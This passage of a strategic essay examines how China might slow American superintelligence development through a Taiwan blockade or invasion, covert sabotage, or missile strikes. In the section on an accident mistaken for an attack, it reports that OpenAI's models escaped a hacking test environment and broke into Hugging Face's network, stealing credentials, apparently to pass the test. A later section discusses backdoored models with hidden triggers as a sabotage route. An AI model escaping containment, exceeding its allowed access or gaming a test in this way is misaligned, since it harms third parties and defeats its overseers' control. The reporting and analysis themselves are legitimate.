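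In the auction example, the later crisis is much more dangerous than the early one. In the early crisis, stopping the project was worth 30 units to China, and the United States would give way once the risk of war passed 2%. Suppose instead that China's deterrent is failing, and stopping the project is worth 300 units to China because everything is at stake. China would then accept a risk of up to 30%. But a war would also do less harm to the United States, say 100 units instead of 1,000, because few Chinese warheads would get through. If finishing the project is still worth 20 units to the United States, it would accept a risk of up to 20%. China could still make the United States give way, but only by raising the risk of nuclear war above 20%, compared with 2% in the early crisis.

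This gives Beijing a reason to make its threats early, when a crisis would be less dangerous and the Americans would have more to fear from a war. But China's leaders would be least sure early on that superintelligence was coming, and most would probably prefer to spend money on submarines and missiles.

China's nuclear weapons may therefore be more useful for deterring a military response to sabotage or an attack on Taiwan. The United States would have to think carefully before answering sabotage with missiles or sending its navy to defend Taiwan, because either could lead to nuclear war. Fearon lists Taiwan among the disputes that nuclear powers might care about enough to run that risk. Beijing has claimed the island for decades, so a threat to fight for it would be much easier to believe than a threat to fight over an AI training run.

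## Invading or blockading Taiwan

China could cut off most of American AI companies' supply of new chips by attacking Taiwan, without striking American territory. The chips already in American data centres would keep running, so how much the attack slowed the United States would depend mainly on how close its developers already were to superintelligence.

### What TSMC makes in Taiwan and Arizona

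Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (2026). The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes a market analyst as saying that every leading AI chip still passes through TSMC's factories. Switching away from Nvidia would do little to reduce this dependence, because OpenAI also chose TSMC to make its first AI chip, Jalapeño, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026). Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, also relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan.

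An AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. TSMC does nearly all of this work in Taiwan, and NOWnews, a Taiwanese news site, reported in October 2026 that TSMC could not keep up with demand. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) point out in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that chips made in Arizona had to go back to Taiwan for packaging before American customers could use them. Until that changes, losing access to Taiwan would hold up the Arizona chips too.

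*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's first Arizona plant was increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips by July 2026. The number labels a generation of technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Vera Rubin needs 3-nanometre chips, which the second plant will make. In October TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the second plant was built and would start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the call. Chen reports that equipment will start arriving at the third plant in September 2027. If that plant takes as long to start up as the second, it will be producing chips in the second half of 2028.

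TSMC is expanding in both the United States and Taiwan. In July it promised another $100 billion for packaging and at least four more plants in Arizona, which brought its American commitments to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). Wei said it would build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (Hartware, 2026) puts the share of TSMC's capacity outside Taiwan at about 20% by 2028. By 2030 the United States might have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for chips of 2 nanometres and below. President Trump has predicted that half of chip manufacturing will be in the United States by 2029, which looks very optimistic given these figures.

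Hartware reports that TSMC now builds a plant abroad in four or five quarters, down from about six. Installing the machines and starting production takes most of another year, so a single new plant takes about two years when everything goes well. After an attack, TSMC would have lost many of its engineers and suppliers, and several plants would be competing for the same scarce lithography machines. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but Nvidia would have to redesign its products for their factories, and neither company has nearly enough spare capacity. Fully replacing the lost production would probably take five years or more.

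### Three ways to cut off the chips

China could destroy Taiwan's chip factories with missiles, which would be the quickest way to do lasting damage. The plants are close to the Chinese coast and too large to hide, and even a small shock or a power cut can ruin the chips inside. But Beijing would be bombing people it claims as its own citizens, and it would probably end up at war with the United States without gaining control of the island.

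A blockade would leave the chip factories standing. Chips are small and valuable, so companies send them by air, and China would have to stop cargo planes as well as ships to halt exports. It could also cut off Taiwan's fuel imports. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only a couple of weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates almost half of its electricity. Without fuel, the government would soon have to choose between powering the chip factories and powering homes and hospitals. China could start a blockade gradually and lift it in return for concessions.

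An invasion would stop Taiwan's exports from the first day and might wreck its chip factories, whoever won. China would need months to assemble the ships and troops, and the United States would see them by satellite. In that time, American companies could rush chips, and perhaps some of the engineers, out of Taiwan.

In *Annexation of Taiwan*, Collins and Erickson (2024) think Beijing would most like to take political control through threats or limited force and capture much of the island's industry intact. They call such a takeover of TSMC "Silicon Škoda Works", after the arms factories that Germany acquired when it occupied the Czech lands without a battle in 1939. This would suit China best, since it could keep the chips and deny them to the United States. But Taiwan's government would have to give in, and Beijing can't count on that before an American company finishes a particular model.

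### How much American AI would slow down

Suppose American developers have 100 units of compute and the amount doubles every year. They would have 141 units after six months, 200 after one year and 400 after two. If new chips stopped arriving today, they would stay at 100 units, which is 29% below the trend after six months, 50% after one year and 75% after two.

Chips already in warehouses, on ships or in half-built data centres would reduce the effect, as would continued production at plants elsewhere. But chips wear out, and their owners could no longer replace them. The table shows how far compute would fall below the trend under different assumptions, all of them invented.

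| What happens after the attack | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips arrive | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| Chips for three more months of growth are already on the way | 16% | 41% | 70% |
| Other factories supply a fifth of the expected new chips | 23% | 40% | 60% |
| Both cushions together | 13% | 32% | 56% |
| No new chips arrive, and a tenth of the old ones fail each year | 33% | 55% | 80% |

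These percentages overstate how long China could delay a project that was already well under way. Suppose the project needs a fixed amount of computing work, and at the normal rate of growth would finish in T years. With compute frozen at today's level it would take:

T′ = (2ᵀ − 1) ÷ 0.69

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which comes from adding up the work done by a stock that doubles every year. The attack would delay a project six months from success by about one month, a project one year away by five months, and a project two years away by 28 months. With both cushions from the table, the delays shrink to a week, two months and nine months.

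Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones. To gain that much time, China would have to attack about 13 months before the Americans would otherwise build superintelligence, or about 20 months before if the Americans had both cushions. It would then be acting on a forecast, probably with poor intelligence. If Beijing waited for clear evidence that superintelligence was a few months away, attacking Taiwan would do almost nothing to prevent it.

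American companies could also move chips to research from serving customers, which takes up much of their compute. If the leading developer used half of its compute for each, it could double its research compute by no longer serving customers, which is as much as it would have gained from a year of growth. Better algorithms would also help by reducing the compute the project needs. Both would make the delay shorter than the formula gives. The delay would be longer if the stock of chips had been growing faster. If it had been tripling every year instead of doubling, a complete cut-off of new chips would leave it 67% below trend after one year instead of 50%.

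A short blockade would do much less. If it stopped all new chips for three months and supplies then returned to normal, American compute would be 13% below trend after six months and 9% after a year. A blockade that ended in a quick political deal might win China concessions on Taiwan, but it would hardly affect the race.

### What China would lose

An invasion or blockade would also damage China's own AI industry. Chinese companies buy some chips made in Taiwan, rent others in foreign data centres and get more through smugglers. Huawei's AI processors have relied on TSMC too. An intermediary ordered probably more than two million parts for them before TSMC stopped the shipments in 2024.

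China would be unlikely to keep the Taiwanese factories running if it captured them. They need spare parts, chemicals and software from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, whose governments would cut them off. ASML can reportedly disable its most advanced machines remotely. Many of the engineers who run the plants would have fled or might refuse to help. China could also lose supplies for its existing factories, which use older ASML machines. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) examines whether such dependence could deter a war. This dependence gives China a reason to wait until it can make the machines itself, but a government that thought it was about to lose everything might not wait.

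Collins and Erickson warn that a major interruption of Taiwan's chip supply could cost the world at least as much output as the Second World War did. Any such estimate is rough, and they want Washington to do much more to deter China. But China depends heavily on trade by sea, and it would be fighting in the waters that trade has to cross. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that its economy is already fragile, with high youth unemployment and a troubled property market.

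### What the war games found

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has run wargames of both an invasion and a blockade. *The First Battle of the Next War* (CSIS, 2023) describes 24 runs of a game in which China invades in 2026. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion and Taiwan remained autonomous, but they lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. EurAsian Times' *10,000 PLA Troops Killed, 150 Fighter Jets Shot Down* gives the Chinese losses as about 10,000 troops and 150 aircraft. CSIS also thought that a failed invasion might destabilise Communist Party rule, so Chinese leaders who invaded to protect the Party from American superintelligence could end up causing its fall.

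These results depend on the United States joining the war quickly and using its bases in Japan. When the designers left American forces out, China won. A Chinese leader who thought the United States would stay out could therefore accept the study's findings and still expect to win.

CSIS's *Lights Out?* (2025) describes 26 war games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 2028 and concludes that a blockade would be damaging and risky for Beijing. The Chinese side's options ranged from sending coast guards aboard merchant ships to attacking American and Japanese forces. In the games that escalated furthest, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and Chinese losses were often higher, according to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025). Most teams escalated even though they did not want to.

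A blockade is a poor choice for a government that wants a mild way to slow American AI. It has to last a long time to make much difference to the stock of compute, and the longer it lasts, the more chances there are for a fight.

American intelligence agencies think China has no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. In March 2026 they assessed that an invasion would be extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure, according to Zaobao's *美企防务主管：AI竞争或增强北京攻台动机* (2026, "US company's defence chief: AI competition may strengthen Beijing's motive to attack Taiwan"). Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that recent corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience have raised doubts about the Chinese armed forces. But Xi might change China's plans if he came to believe that American superintelligence was near.

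### Whether export controls make an attack more likely

Many people in Taiwan and the United States have hoped that the chip industry would protect the island, because China needed the chips and would not want to disturb the factories that made them. They called this the "silicon shield".

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls are turning Taiwan's chip factories from a deterrent into a target. China can no longer buy the best Taiwanese chips, so it has less to lose if the factories stop, while American AI companies depend on them more than ever. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, made a similar argument in 2025. According to *Zaobao*, Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who now runs the defence business of the software company Palantir, warned in October 2026 that if Beijing thinks the American lead has become too large, it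 might try to stop further progress by taking control of Taiwan. Palantir sells AI to the American armed forces, so Gallagher has an interest in the subject.

The more China relies on Taiwan's chips, the less an attack would narrow the American lead in compute. Suppose American companies have 70 units of compute and Chinese companies have 10, and both would double their stock in a year. If all new American chips depend on Taiwan and an attack cuts off the supply to everyone, American compute stays at 70. If China makes all its new chips at home, it still reaches 20, and the American advantage falls from 7 to 1 to 3.5 to 1. If half of China's new chips depend on Taiwan, it reaches only 15, and the advantage falls to about 4.7 to 1. If all of them do, the advantage remains 7 to 1.

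The Council on Foreign Relations argues that AI has done little to change Beijing's view of Taiwan. The Communist Party wanted the island long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to getting it. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. That rule would make little sense if China wanted Taiwan for its chip factories.

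This is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to seize the factories, but not against the idea that China might want them destroyed. As the example shows, China would lose less by wrecking TSMC if it had already stopped using the company, so the proposed rule could weaken the shield further. The rule is probably just meant to protect Chinese industry from the next round of American controls.

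A better objection is that the controls also make a delay less useful to China. With few chips of its own, China might be unable to catch up even if American progress stopped for a year. Lifting the controls would give China more to lose in a war, but also more compute to exploit any delay, and it could stockpile imported chips before attacking. Still, the controls probably add to China's motive to attack, because they make it less dependent on Taiwan and more afraid of being left behind. It is hard to say how much they add, and even Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think politics will matter more to Beijing than AI.

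The United States has partly reversed the policy. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue, and the Commerce Department issued rules for the sales in January. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so every order gave a Chinese company a reason to want the factories open. But the chip is two generations older than Vera Rubin, and in early 2026 Chinese officials held up purchases because they wanted companies to use domestic chips. Chinese officials also know that an American president can stop the sales at any time. The sales may have made China's chip shortage somewhat less urgent, but they did little to restore the shield.

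Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also argue that China has a reason to act before TSMC's American plants are ready, because cutting off Taiwan will hurt the United States less as those plants take over more of the work. Combined with the calculation above, this means AI could be a good reason to attack only within a fairly narrow range of dates. If superintelligence is less than about a year away, cutting off new chips comes too late. If it is ten years away, the Americans will have other factories, and China will probably have better chips of its own. The motive is strongest if Chinese leaders expect superintelligence in two to five years, roughly when many in the American AI industry expect it.

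### How AI could tip the decision

The prospect of slowing American AI could tip China into a war over Taiwan, even though the war would probably harm China far more than the slowdown could help it. China would also be fighting for control of Taiwan. Suppose it values that control at 60 units, has a 50% chance of winning and expects the war to do it 40 units of harm. The expected result is 0.5 × 60 − 40 = −10, so it does not attack. If it also expects to gain 15 units from slowing American AI, the total becomes +5, so it attacks.

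China would gain the 60 units from taking Taiwan only if it won, but it would probably gain the 15 from stopping the factories even if it lost. A leader worried about AI might therefore accept worse military odds than one who wanted only the island. With these numbers, an attack becomes worthwhile at a 42% chance of victory instead of 67%.

This depends on Beijing expecting the delay to be useful, and it leaves out what the United States would do next. A war would end most American doubts about treating China as an enemy. Washington could take over the leading AI companies, give them every chip in the country and drop any plan to share the benefits with China. If China also lost the war, it would face an American superintelligence a year or two later with a ruined navy and no goodwill. Chinese leaders who expected this might value the delay at well under 15, or even below zero.

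For these reasons, AI seems more likely to bring forward a war Beijing was already close to choosing than to cause one on its own. The political calendar could matter. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point to the Communist Party congress in late 2027, which may be Xi's last as leader, and to the presidential elections in Taiwan and the United States in 2028. A Chinese leader already considering acting in those years could see American AI as one more reason not to wait.

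### A war over Taiwan that spreads to data centres

A war could also start for reasons unrelated to AI. Taiwan might move towards formal independence, for example, or two ships might collide during a blockade drill. Once the war had begun, Chinese commanders might see American data centres as military targets.

China would have less to lose by attacking American AI data centres during a war over Taiwan than before one. In peacetime, much of what deters it is the prospect of sanctions and war, and both would already have happened. Consistent with this, most attacks on nuclear programmes have come in wartime.

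The damage from a strike on a data centre would also last longer if Taiwan's factories had already stopped. Suppose China destroyed a campus with a tenth of American compute. If the stock normally doubles every year, the United States would recover in less than two months. Without Taiwan's factories, there would be few new chips to replace the lost ones, and the loss could last for years. The strike would also make the loss of Taiwan more damaging.

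China might also see the data centres as military targets. 聯合新聞網's *美前議員示警：AI競賽恐促習近平奪台 拿台積電挾持全球* (2026, "Former US congressman warns AI race may push Xi to take Taiwan") reported that American forces used Palantir's Maven system, which helps with surveillance and choosing targets, in operations against Iran. If they used similar systems to find Chinese ships, a Chinese commander could argue that the computers running those systems were as legitimate a target as a radar station. Iran set a precedent by attacking data centres in the Gulf during the war of 2026.

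China would still have strong reasons not to fire missiles at the American mainland. Its best hope in a war over Taiwan would be that Americans decided the island was not worth fighting for, and missiles landing in Texas or Virginia would make that much less likely. They would also invite attacks on Chinese cities and data centres and raise the risk of nuclear war. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and hidden sabotage. It would be under more pressure to go further if American missiles were hitting ports and airfields on the Chinese mainland, or if it was losing the war.

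## Sabotage that hides who did it

China could also try to slow American AI without fighting over Taiwan or admitting what it had done. A cyberattack or an agent inside a company costs far less than an invasion, and the United States can retaliate only if it knows who was responsible.

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains that governments often deter attacks by making them unlikely to succeed, but that this works only if the attacker would lose a lot by trying. A leader who would lose almost nothing has little reason not to try, even if the attack will probably fail. In the test used earlier, with the harm from defeat set at 100, a secret operation with an expected loss of 1 is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of defeat by more than one percentage point.

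### What sabotage could delay

How much time China would gain depends mostly on how quickly the Americans could repair the damage.

A cyberattack could interrupt the training of a model, but large training runs often break down without one. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. The chips still did useful work more than 90% of the time, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and restart from the latest one. An attack that only crashed the system might therefore delay training by hours, though the delay might be weeks if the company had to rebuild its whole network before trusting it again.

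Past cyberattacks have mostly had temporary effects, according to *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Ukraine recovered quickly from the cyberattacks on its communications and energy systems that accompanied Russia's 2022 invasion. When American forces went into Venezuela, Caracas lost power only briefly. The paper cites Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. A rushed operation, for example, is more likely to do little damage or to escape the hackers' control.

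Bahrami and colleagues think AI is removing these limits, because AI agents can run many operations at once without a large team. They propose comparing how often attacks succeed with how quickly the target recovers. If each successful attack stops a project for three days, the project loses a tenth of its time to one attack a month, but one every three days stops it completely, even though the damage from each is easy to repair. Four of the paper's five writers work for companies that sell security products, and defenders can use AI too, so the change may be smaller than Bahrami and colleagues expect.

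Tampering with the supply chain means hiding a fault in equipment or software before it reaches the data centre. The saboteur has to start early, often without knowing where a part will end up. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and nobody noticed for about nine months. They used their access for spying, but could also have used it for sabotage. Replacing faulty hardware could take months, compared with days or weeks for software, and one faulty part might make the owner distrust thousands of others.

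An insider can do damage that an outsider can't. In 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model, and later sued him for about $1.1 million. The losses were rumoured to be much higher, but ByteDance called the rumours exaggerated and said its commercial products were unaffected. A single insider would probably delay a project by days or weeks, and perhaps by months if nobody noticed. After discovering the sabotage, the company might restrict what its other researchers could see and change, which would slow them down for much longer.

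Damage to power lines or fibre-optic cables is usually quick to repair, because storms and digging accidents cause it often. In December 2022 attackers damaged two electricity substations in North Carolina and cut off about 45,000 customers. The utility restored power within four days, but the police had still not charged anyone more than two years later. The largest pieces of grid equipment can take more than a year to replace, but utilities keep some spares and can often reroute power. Even a long outage at one campus would leave its owner's other sites running.

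### How exposed American companies are

Harris and Harris (2025) give one of the bleakest public accounts of American security in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They run Gladstone AI, an American firm that studies AI and national security, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and builders of data centres. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They also warned that American data centres rely on Chinese-made components, some of which China could use for spying or sabotage, and that moving their production to the United States would take years.

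Several of the national security professionals interviewed described how China might combine theft with sabotage. It would watch an American company get close to superintelligence, steal what it needed to reproduce the work, and then secretly disrupt the company while Chinese developers finished the job. Once China had what it wanted to copy, it would lose one of a fast follower's main reasons to leave American laboratories alone. But China has much less compute, so it might need a long time to finish, and the sabotage would have to last at least that long.

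The study is more convincing about weak security than about how far China has already penetrated the companies. It cites public cases, including a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and Chinese hackers who obtained a key to Microsoft's cloud services. These show that China has the skill and the interest, but not that it has penetrated every company. Most of the witnesses are anonymous and some passages are blacked out, so outsiders can't check the strongest claims. Harris and Harris also want much tighter security and are planning for a possible national superintelligence project. Many of the insiders they spoke to were already worried about their employers. Harris and Harris acknowledge that most of the companies had improved their security somewhat since 2024.

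The public cases also concern spying, not sabotage. A hacker who can copy a model may be able to damage it too, but spying carries different risks from sabotage, because governments expect to be spied on and rarely treat it as an attack.

### Turning Americans against data centres

China could also encourage Americans to block new data centres. In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT users, probably Chinese, who had generated posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They posed as Americans but wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It found no sign that the posts had reached many people.

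In August the social network X said it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which had posted against AI data centres (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). A researcher at Clemson University checked the accounts X had named and found that most had received no engagement (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). Chinese experts called OpenAI's accusation about China-linked ChatGPT accounts baseless and said the real problems were America's strained power supply and ageing grid (Global Times, *OpenAI’s China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence*).

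Local opposition can delay data centres. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building them in their own communities. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary agreed to cut a planned campus about twice the size of Manhattan by three quarters. But this opposition comes from real residents, and a few hundred ignored accounts add almost nothing to it. Even a successful campaign would block future sites but leave existing ones running.

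O'Leary claimed that two Utah organisations were working for the Chinese government, and that one had received millions of dollars from the Communist Party. Both denied it. Tax records showed that one of them, a non-profit, had an income of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with earlier years. Investors in a project have a reason to blame its troubles on a foreign enemy, and they might do the same if a data centre caught fire.

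### Finding the culprit and naming it

Investigators start with technical evidence, such as the attackers' code, servers and working hours. Attackers can fake much of this. When hackers disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, they planted clues that pointed to North Korea, but American intelligence concluded that the hackers were Russian.

Secret intelligence, such as an intercepted message or an informer's report, can identify an attacker when the technical evidence is inconclusive. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 cyberattack on Sony Pictures only 25 days after it came to light, reportedly with help from American spies who were already inside North Korean networks.

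A government that knows who carried out an attack must still decide whether to accuse them publicly. An accusation can reveal how the government found out, and it creates pressure to respond. In 2015, the United States discovered that the records of more than 20 million people had been stolen from the government's personnel office. American officials privately blamed China, but President Obama's administration chose not to accuse it formally. During the Korean War, the American government knew that Soviet pilots were secretly fighting American ones but kept quiet, partly because it feared the public would demand a wider war.

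A saboteur can therefore escape retaliation even after being caught. But Washington can retaliate in secret, without proving anything to the public. If an American company suffered sabotage just before it reached superintelligence, China would be the first suspect regardless of the evidence. So Russia, which Delaney thinks might have more reason to attack than China does, could sabotage an American laboratory and expect Beijing to get the blame.

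Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers that broke into American infrastructure. Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies exposed the group in May 2023, when it had been active for about two years. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some for at least five years. Many of these networks held little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. China denied this. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Chinese officials had nearly admitted it at a private meeting in December 2024, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan.

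The hackers stayed hidden for years because they did no damage. If China used such access to cause widespread blackouts, it would be the obvious suspect. China also loses the access whenever the Americans find it, so its leaders might feel pressure to use it early in a crisis.

Finding out who caused a large explosion can take years. On 26 September 2022, explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which ran under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Many people in the West suspected Russia, which blamed Britain and the United States. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without naming a culprit. German prosecutors came to suspect a group of Ukrainians, and Italian police arrested one of them in August 2025, almost three years after the explosions. Ukraine's government denies any involvement.

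An investigation that long might outlast the race to superintelligence. It could also produce an answer that nobody wanted to act on. By 2025 Germany was one of Ukraine's main weapons suppliers and had little reason to quarrel over who had given the order.

### An accident that looked like an attack

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent system had broken into its internal network. The system stole credentials and moved through several groups of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not know which model was behind the attack and had reported the attack to law enforcement. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not identify whose agent it was.

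It belonged to OpenAI. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, and they had escaped the isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them pass. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI worked this out. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI found that its agents had attacked another piece of software. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own models had broken in.

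OpenAI announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies' first accounts differed on how the agents got in. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and, on 30 July, of which outside organisations were involved.

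Five days is quick, and was possible only because OpenAI had records of what its agents had done and was willing to confess. Chinese intelligence would not have shared its records or confessed. If the same accident had happened during a blockade of Taiwan, American leaders might have spent those five days deciding how to punish China for it.

American companies could also make the opposite mistake. Now that they know their own models can do this, they might take a real Chinese attack for another accident and lose time searching their own records.

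### Why a large campaign would be hard to hide

Mueller points out that attacks small or subtle enough to hide may also have limited effects. He thinks physically crippling the American AI industry would take far more than a few small attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that stopping a rival would mean hitting hundreds of targets, which neither country could do without nuclear weapons.

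Suppose each successful act of sabotage delays the Americans by one week and has a 10% chance of being traced to China. If the chances are independent, the risk grows like this:

| Acts of sabotage | Total delay | Chance that at least one is traced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 10% |
| 5 | 5 weeks | 41% |
| 13 | 3 months | 75% |
| 26 | 6 months | 94% |

China is about six or seven months behind, so it would need roughly the number of attacks in the last row to catch up, and it would almost certainly be identified. The real risk would probably be even higher, because investigators learn from each attack and can compare it with earlier ones.

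China would also have to disrupt several companies at once. If it delayed only OpenAI, then Anthropic or Google might reach superintelligence first. One company with repeated failures might blame its own engineers, but similar failures at three competitors in the same month would look like coordinated sabotage.

AI agents could make attacks more frequent, but they also leave a great deal of evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, most of which failed. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and used AI to analyse them in hours instead of days. American companies' models blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. Investigators who suspected China of an attack might not want to rely on a Chinese model.

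The trade-off is weaker in a close race. If Chinese developers were only a month behind, four or five small acts of sabotage could be enough, and in the example those acts would have a better than even chance of remaining secret. China is therefore most likely to get away with sabotage when it is only slightly behind, which is also when its leaders have least reason to despair. If they thought China could never catch up, they would need a long delay, which would be hard to hide.

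### A fault that nobody notices

Secretly corrupting a model might avoid this trade-off, because the damage could be large without being visible. Stuxnet worked for a time partly because it hid the fault from the people running the machines.

China could make an American model slightly worse than it should be. Suppose the Americans are a year from superintelligence and sabotage slows their progress by 10%. The project would then take 13.3 months instead of 12, so China would gain less than six weeks. To gain six months, it would have to slow the work by a third. Developers use small models to predict how well a large one will perform, so they would probably notice a shortfall of that size. They might not suspect sabotage at first, since new methods often disappoint, but they would look for the cause.

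A flaw that appears only in certain circumstances could be more damaging. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model can behave normally until it meets a particular cue, and that standard safety training may not remove the hidden behaviour. If a company found such a flaw at the end of a four-month training run, it could lose all four months, plus the time needed to find out which saved copies it could trust. A single operation might then delay the company almost as long as China needs. If the company never found the flaw, the model might fail when the United States most relied on it.

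This kind of sabotage is the most serious exception to Mueller's argument, but it would be very hard to carry out. The saboteur would need deep access to a well-guarded project and would have to predict how its developers would later change the model. The flaw would also have to survive further training and testing. It might endanger China too, because nobody can be sure what a superintelligence with a hidden flaw would do. If Chinese spies stole the same model, Chinese developers would have to find and remove the flaw before they could use the model safely.

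Beijing would also have trouble telling whether such an operation had worked. An American company that fell behind schedule would probably keep quiet about it, and one that announced a breakthrough might be exaggerating. If American models kept improving, Chinese leaders could conclude that the sabotage had failed when it was about to succeed, and start considering an attack whose results they could see by satellite.

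## Open missile strikes on American data centres

China could photograph the damage from a missile strike by satellite the same day. But the strike would be an open attack on American territory, which no nuclear-armed state has ever attempted. Suppose Chinese leaders accepted that risk and decided to destroy one large data centre near Phoenix, Arizona, with conventional missiles.

### What could reach Arizona

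Delaney writes that the United States apparently could not know that a strike with either of two Chinese long-range missiles, the DF-41 and the DF-5B, was non-nuclear. He thinks this might make Beijing especially reluctant to fire missiles at data centres, because Washington could mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one.

The Pentagon's latest report on China's forces, from December 2025, lists a conventionally armed version of another missile, the DF-27, as in service, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres (Erickson 2025, *The Pentagon’s New China Report*). Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, considers China the first country publicly known to have a conventional missile of intercontinental range. According to The Tribune, the DF-27 can reach Alaska, Hawaii and the north-west of the continental United States.

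Arizona is outside that range. Phoenix is about 8,800 kilometres from the nearest point in China, which is in the far north-east on the Russian border. The big campuses in Texas, Tennessee and Virginia are further away. But published ranges are only estimates, so being 800 kilometres out of range does not give Phoenix much protection.

China has few other ways to hit Arizona openly without nuclear weapons. Its bombers would have to refuel over the Pacific and get past American fighters. A submarine could bring cruise missiles within range, but it would have to cross an ocean that the US Navy watches closely. The ballistic missiles on China's submarines are nuclear weapons, and not all of them could reach Arizona from home waters. In July 2026 China tested what analysts think was an older type, the JL-2, over more than 7,200 kilometres. That range is too short to reach the continental United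 States from waters near China (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*).

China could also try to smuggle drones into the United States and launch them from there. Ukraine did this in Russia in June 2025, using trucks to bring in drones that hit bombers at air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. Small drones carry little explosive, though, and such an attack would be closer to sabotage than to an open strike.

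### What Washington would know

If China fired a missile at an American data centre, the president would know who had fired it before it landed. American satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and would probably pick up the launch within a minute or two. They would show that the missile came from China, and radars would soon show roughly where it was heading. By contrast, it took almost three years to arrest a suspect in the Nord Stream explosions.

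The president would not know what the missile carried. Erickson notes that the 2024 edition of the Pentagon report listed a possible nuclear warhead for the DF-27 as well as conventional ones. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the 2025 edition concentrates on new information and does not repeat every older assessment. The Pentagon has therefore probably not ruled out a nuclear version. Delaney's point still holds, because although China now has a conventional missile that can reach part of the continental United States, it can't prove to Washington that a particular missile is conventional.

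19FortyFive's *China’s ‘Conventional’ DF-27 ICBM* warns that leaders who cannot quickly tell whether an incoming missile is conventional or nuclear may assume it is nuclear. The War Zone's *China May Acquire Conventionally Armed ICBMs* adds that they would have very little time to decide, and that the United States reserves the right to answer a severe enough non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

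A single missile on its way to Phoenix would probably not start a nuclear war by mistake. It could not disarm the United States, whose missile submarines would survive almost any attack, so the president could wait half an hour to see what it did. A hundred missiles would be much more dangerous. The DF-27 can reach a base for missile submarines in Washington State and a field of nuclear missiles in Montana, so officers who saw a large salvo approaching the north-west might conclude that China was trying to destroy those nuclear forces.

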